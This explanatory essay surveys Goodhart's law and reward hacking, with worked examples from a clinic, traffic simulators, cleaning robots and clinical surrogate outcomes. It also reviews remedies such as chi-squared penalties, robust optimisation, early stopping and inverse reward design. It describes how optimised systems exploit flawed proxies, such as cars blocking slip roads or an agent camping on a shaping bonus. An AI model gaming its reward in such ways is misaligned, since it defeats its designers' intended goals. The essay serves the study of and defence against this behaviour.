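Regressional Goodhart happens even if the relationship between score and quality never changes. Every score contains some error, and picking the highest score favours options with a large positive error. Suppose a score is the sum of quality and error, which are independent and each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An option that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and says regressional Goodhart seems the easiest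 variant to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct the estimate. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid it. These views are compatible, because correcting the estimate from 4 to 2 doesn't change which player ranks first if every player's score is equally noisy.

With errors like these, a higher score still means higher expected quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) that the result of optimising a proxy depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose a judge model malfunctions on one answer in 1,000 and gives it the maximum score, whatever its quality. If a developer picks the top answer out of ten, there is a 1% chance that any of them has triggered the fault. Out of 10,000, the top answer will almost certainly be one that did. If malfunctions are unrelated to quality, the developer ends up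 with an ordinary answer and the extra selection was useless, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, bad answers trigger malfunctions more often, so the extra selection was harmful.

In causal Goodhart, the designer's intervention breaks the correlation between the proxy and the goal. Patients who take many calls may do well because they are motivated to look after themselves, and phoning an unmotivated patient more often won't motivate her. Manheim and Garrabrant also mention a teacher who changes her students' grades, which raises the measure without teaching the students anything.

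In adversarial Goodhart, other people with their own aims adapt to the proxy. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras. Publishers responded to a reward in a similar way when they wrote more divisive posts after Facebook changed its weights. Records from a wider range of staffing levels would help the clinic, but more data about past posts wouldn't have stopped publishers from adapting.

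### Leaving something out of the reward

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when an incomplete reward is certain to do harm. In its model, the world has several attributes, people want more of each, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The reward increases with some attributes and ignores the others.

If optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute the reward omits must be at its minimum, which in the clinic means no visits. Otherwise the program could score higher by reducing an omitted attribute a little and using the freed resources to increase one that the reward includes.

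Their main theorem is that, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimisation eventually pushes the outcome below any given level, whichever attributes the reward includes. This holds if and only if, for every level of the outcome, the achievable states at least that good form a bounded set. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this condition, because the benefit of one more unit of a rewarded attribute shrinks while the harm from giving up the others doesn't. The clinic's loss stops at 1 because visits can't go below zero, but pollution or debt can grow much further.

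Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a social media feed. The outcome is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose a feed starts with 2, 4, 6 and 6, a total of 18, and the company rewards only revenue and engagement quality. If no attribute can go below zero, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero, which lowers the total to 14.1. In their own simulation, the outcome rose at first and later fell below its starting level for every pair of attributes they tried as the proxy.

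The least realistic assumption is that every attribute competes with the others from the start. A car that brakes gently uses less fuel and frightens its passenger less, so a reward for saving fuel can also improve comfort. But a program that optimises hard will use up the improvements that benefit both first, so the assumption becomes more realistic as optimisation continues.

Adding the wrong term can do as much damage as omitting one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which the reward includes a small bonus for something useful only as a step towards the goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points, but the program then has to wait about 1,000 steps before it can try again, so it averages about 0.1 points a step. If the designer adds 5 points for each step spent at the entrance to the goal, the program will stay there forever, although the bonus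 is only a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal. A hint based on the change in potential wouldn't have this fault, because staying in one place would earn nothing.

### Why no simpler proxy is completely safe

The true reward is the one that captures the intended outcome exactly. A designer might hope for a simpler proxy that never conflicts with it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other.

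Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone, this proxy is safe, because no set of clean rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic isn't safe, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would value twice as much.

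If the robot is allowed to act at random, even the safe proxy becomes hackable. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else. Another cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, by 0.6 to 0.5, but the owner prefers the second, by 1.5 to 0.6.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, a change of policy that raises the proxy reward can lower the true reward if the system can choose its actions with any probabilities. The only exceptions are when the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

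This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy does each thing, so each reward is like a flat, tilted surface with policies as points on it. If two surfaces tilt in different directions, some direction goes uphill on one and downhill on the other. Probabilities can change by any small amount, so some policy lies a short step away in that direction. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't help, because small steps are still possible among them. With a finite list of policies, however, a safe proxy that differs from the true reward always exists.

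The theorem's assumptions are mild, but its definition of safety is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however small the resulting loss and however unlikely training is to produce those policies. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, and stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated random pairs of true and proxy rewards in small artificial environments and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Real designers don't choose rewards at random, so their proxies may fail more or less often than this. Still, the experiments show that optimising a proxy often causes no loss even when it ranks some policies differently from the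 true reward.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a less strict standard. They start from a known base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking, in their definition, occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves.

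One example from Laidlaw and colleagues is a traffic simulator in which some of the cars are automated. The true reward is shorter commutes and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, the two are correlated. When the researchers optimised average speed, the automated cars blocked the slip roads. Motorway traffic then moved freely, but the cars behind the automated ones never got onto the motorway.

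How much a new policy can go wrong depends on how far it departs from the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures this distance:

χ² = the sum over all situations and actions of (new share of time − old share)² / old share

Suppose the base policy spends 10% of its time on the motorway and the new policy spends 25%, with everything else in the same proportions. Then χ² is 0.15² / 0.1 + 0.15² / 0.9, or 0.25. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

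true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r

where r is the correlation and each gain is the improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy.

The proxy equals r times the true reward plus an error. Under the base policy, the error averages zero and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Changing the policy can shift the average error by at most this standard deviation times √χ². Any proxy gain beyond that limit must come from the true reward.

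If r is 0.8, √(1 − r²) is 0.6. When the policy that uses the motorway more gains 0.4 on the proxy, error can explain at most 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of that gain, so the true gain is at least (0.4 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.125. Another policy spends 70% of its time on a ring road that the base policy used 10% of the time, and gains 1 on the proxy. Its χ² is 4, so error could explain up to 0.6 × √4 = 1.2, and the lower limit on the true gain is (1 − 1.2) / 0.8 = −0.25. This policy may still be an improvement, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

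The bound is useless if the new policy does something that never happened under the base policy, because χ² is then infinite. The designer also has to know r, which means measuring the true reward somehow. For a driverless taxi, the designer could ask passengers to rate a few hundred ordinary trips and compare their ratings with the proxy, but any errors in the ratings would affect the estimate of r. Laidlaw and colleagues also found cases in which a better policy exists but the bound can't guarantee any improvement.

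### Surrogate outcomes in medicine

Medical researchers met the same problem in clinical trials. Waiting for deaths or heart attacks can take years, so a trial may measure a surrogate outcome instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size. A good surrogate has to predict health and also show how the treatment affects it.

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug for irregular heartbeats, a condition doctors knew was associated with cardiac death. The drug reduced the irregular heartbeats and was approved, but later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate (a measure used in place of the real outcome) that is associated with better health, but makes health worse.

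Suppose a trial has 1,000 patients in each group, and the drug halves the number with irregular heartbeats but raises everyone's risk of death by five percentage points.

| | Patients without the drug | Deaths | Patients with the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 400 | 40 (10%) | 200 | 30 (15%) |
| Regular heartbeat | 600 | 18 (3%) | 800 | 64 (8%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 58 | 1,000 | 94 |

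A researcher who looked only at the surrogate would expect deaths to fall from 58 to 44 (10% of 200 plus 3% of 800), but they rise to 94. An irregular heartbeat predicts death in both groups, so rechecking this correlation wouldn't reveal the problem.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter criterion. The surrogate must predict the true outcome, and patients with the same value of the surrogate must have the same expected outcome whether or not they had the treatment. The treatment's whole effect then passes through the surrogate. A regular heartbeat fails this criterion for the drug in the table, because patients who have one face a 3% risk of death without the drug and 8% with it. In the ARMMAN programme, listening would also fail if a health worker's call helped a woman other than by getting her to listen, but there, using listening as the measure would understate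 the call's benefit.

A direct effect doesn't always make a surrogate useless. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* points out that if a drug's toxicity is unrelated to the surrogate, improvements in the surrogate could still predict improvements in survival. If toxicity increases in proportion to the benefit, survival might not improve at all. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to compare treatments' effects on the surrogate with their effects on survival across several trials, because following patients within a single trial isn't enough.

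Laidlaw and colleagues' bound wouldn't have helped with a new drug, because if nobody took the drug under the base policy, any policy that uses it is infinitely far from the base policy.

### Staying close to a known policy

The bound suggests subtracting a penalty that grows with √χ² from the proxy reward. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in several simulators where they knew the true reward, and compared it with penalising differences in the actions taken in each situation, as language model developers usually do. The table shows results from three of the tests. Numbers closer to zero are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

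| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic restrictions | Insulin dosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Insulin dosing shows why it can be better to limit the situations a policy reaches than to limit only its actions. The proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin each time, so every dose looks nearly normal while the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that penalties on actions alone can't guarantee an improvement in general. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalties on actions and penalties on situations are equivalent. In that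 setting, the χ² penalty did slightly better than the usual KL penalty, which grows much more slowly when an answer becomes far more common than it was under the starting model.

However, a policy kept close to the base policy can't discover much that is new. Training with the χ² penalty on situations and actions achieved about 85% of the possible improvement on the traffic and insulin-dosing tasks, but only 11% on the pandemic task. These figures are also somewhat optimistic because each uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength this way, although the χ² penalty worked reasonably well over a range of strengths.

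Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact worst case. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, find the one that is worst for the current policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible against it. In the same units, their guarantee is

true gain ≥ r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

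For the policy that used the motorway more, this gives 0.14 instead of 0.125. If the designer knows that the true reward is a weighted sum of certain features, the method can also show which weights would do the most harm, so that a person can inspect them.

Liu and colleagues report that their method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in all five environments they tried. This is partly expected, since it maximises worst-case reward. More usefully, they also found higher and steadier average rewards over a wide range of correlations. Both methods still depend on the designer's estimate of r.

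### Stopping early

The clinic could also stop increasing calls at a = 0.5, if it knew where that point was. Karwowski and colleagues propose a stopping rule that doesn't require measuring the true reward. They treat each reward as a direction in the space of policies, and the designer supplies an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If that limit is 30 degrees, a step within 60 degrees of the proxy's direction is at most 90 degrees from the true reward's, so it can't lower the true reward. As optimisation continues, the limits on which policies are possible force the program to turn away from the proxy's direction. The program stops before taking a step that could lower the true reward.

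The stopping rule gives up some improvement because it guards against the worst-case true reward function within the limit. In most of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the true reward never fell, so continuing to optimise would often have been harmless. The designer has to set the limit high enough to keep the guarantee, but setting it too high may stop optimisation almost at once.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

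Both of these remedies take the proxy as given. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as a clue to what the designer wants. Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind, so the reward is informative about those situations and much less informative about others. The system therefore works out which true rewards could have led someone to write this one:

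P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The first term on the right is large if the written reward produces behaviour that scores highly under the true reward in the environment the designer had in mind.

Suppose a designer in a warm city writes a reward that deducts 1 point for each minute a driverless taxi travels. The taxi later works in a cold city, where an icy road would save 10 minutes. The designer may not mind ice, or may want a 50-point penalty for driving on it. The written reward doesn't show which, because both preferences lead to the same trips in a city without ice. If the taxi assigns a 10% chance to the penalty, the icy road has an expected gain of 10 − 5 = 5 points. A risk-averse taxi would still take the longer road, because the icy one could leave it 40 points worse off.

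The same caution would keep the taxi off a new road surface that is safe. The method also needs a set of possible true rewards to choose from, and if none of them includes ice, the taxi can't be uncertain about it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the other main assumption, that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the training environment. This may be too generous, because some people in Booth and colleagues' experiment submitted rewards that failed even in the easiest versions of a simple game.

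### Constraints in place of weights

If the clinic required at least 0.4 units of visits and then maximised calls, it would end up at a = 0.6, with an outcome of 1.41, very close to the best possible. But someone has to measure the visits and choose the minimum, and a minimum of 0.8 would lower the outcome to 1.34. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints.

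In a fixed situation, a constraint is equivalent to a weight. For example, maximising √a + 0.82√b also gives a = 0.6. The two differ when circumstances change. If the clinic loses half its staff, the constraint keeps visits at 0.4 and leaves only 0.1 for calls, for an outcome of 0.95. The weight would give 0.3 to calls and 0.2 to visits, for an outcome of 0.99. A constraint is therefore better for something that should never be traded away, such as ACAS X's ban on a second reversal, and worse for something people would partly give up in hard times.

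Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a more general constraint, under which the program must leave everything the reward omits unchanged. If the reward correctly values the attributes it includes, any proxy gain is then a real gain. But the constraint requires identifying everything to leave alone, including attributes nobody thought of. The program can also improve things only by using spare resources or trading the included attributes against each other, so it could do nothing in the clinic, where all the staff time is in use.

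### Measuring the intended outcome again

A proxy that works now may stop working later, so designers can periodically check it against the intended outcome and change the reward. In the clinic, staff could check whether patients would gain more from a little extra time on calls or on visits. At a = 0.2, extra time on calls helps about twice as much, so the clinic rewards calls. At a = 0.3, it still helps about 1.5 times as much. At a = 0.5, the gains are equal, and the clinic stops rewarding calls.

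Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this approach gives steady improvement in their model, provided that the reward always covers the attributes that matter most at the time and people remain able to change it. The program must also be efficient, meaning it reduces an omitted attribute only to gain something the reward includes. An inefficient program could do enormous damage for a tiny gain before anyone checked, and the only policy with a guarantee would be to switch it off immediately.

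*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) studies how to correct a proxy with feedback. It proves that, under its assumptions, a policy that is optimal for the repaired reward does at least as well on the true reward as the reference policy, which is the same threshold Laidlaw and colleagues use. The proof doesn't guarantee the highest achievable true reward.

Measurements have to be frequent enough to keep up with the changes the program makes. If the clinic's program moved from a = 0.2 to a = 0.9 before anyone checked, the outcome would already have fallen from 1.34 to 1.26. A clinic might be able to survey its patients every month. Mid-air collisions are too rare to provide frequent measurements, so engineers have to rely mainly on simulations and on limits set in advance.
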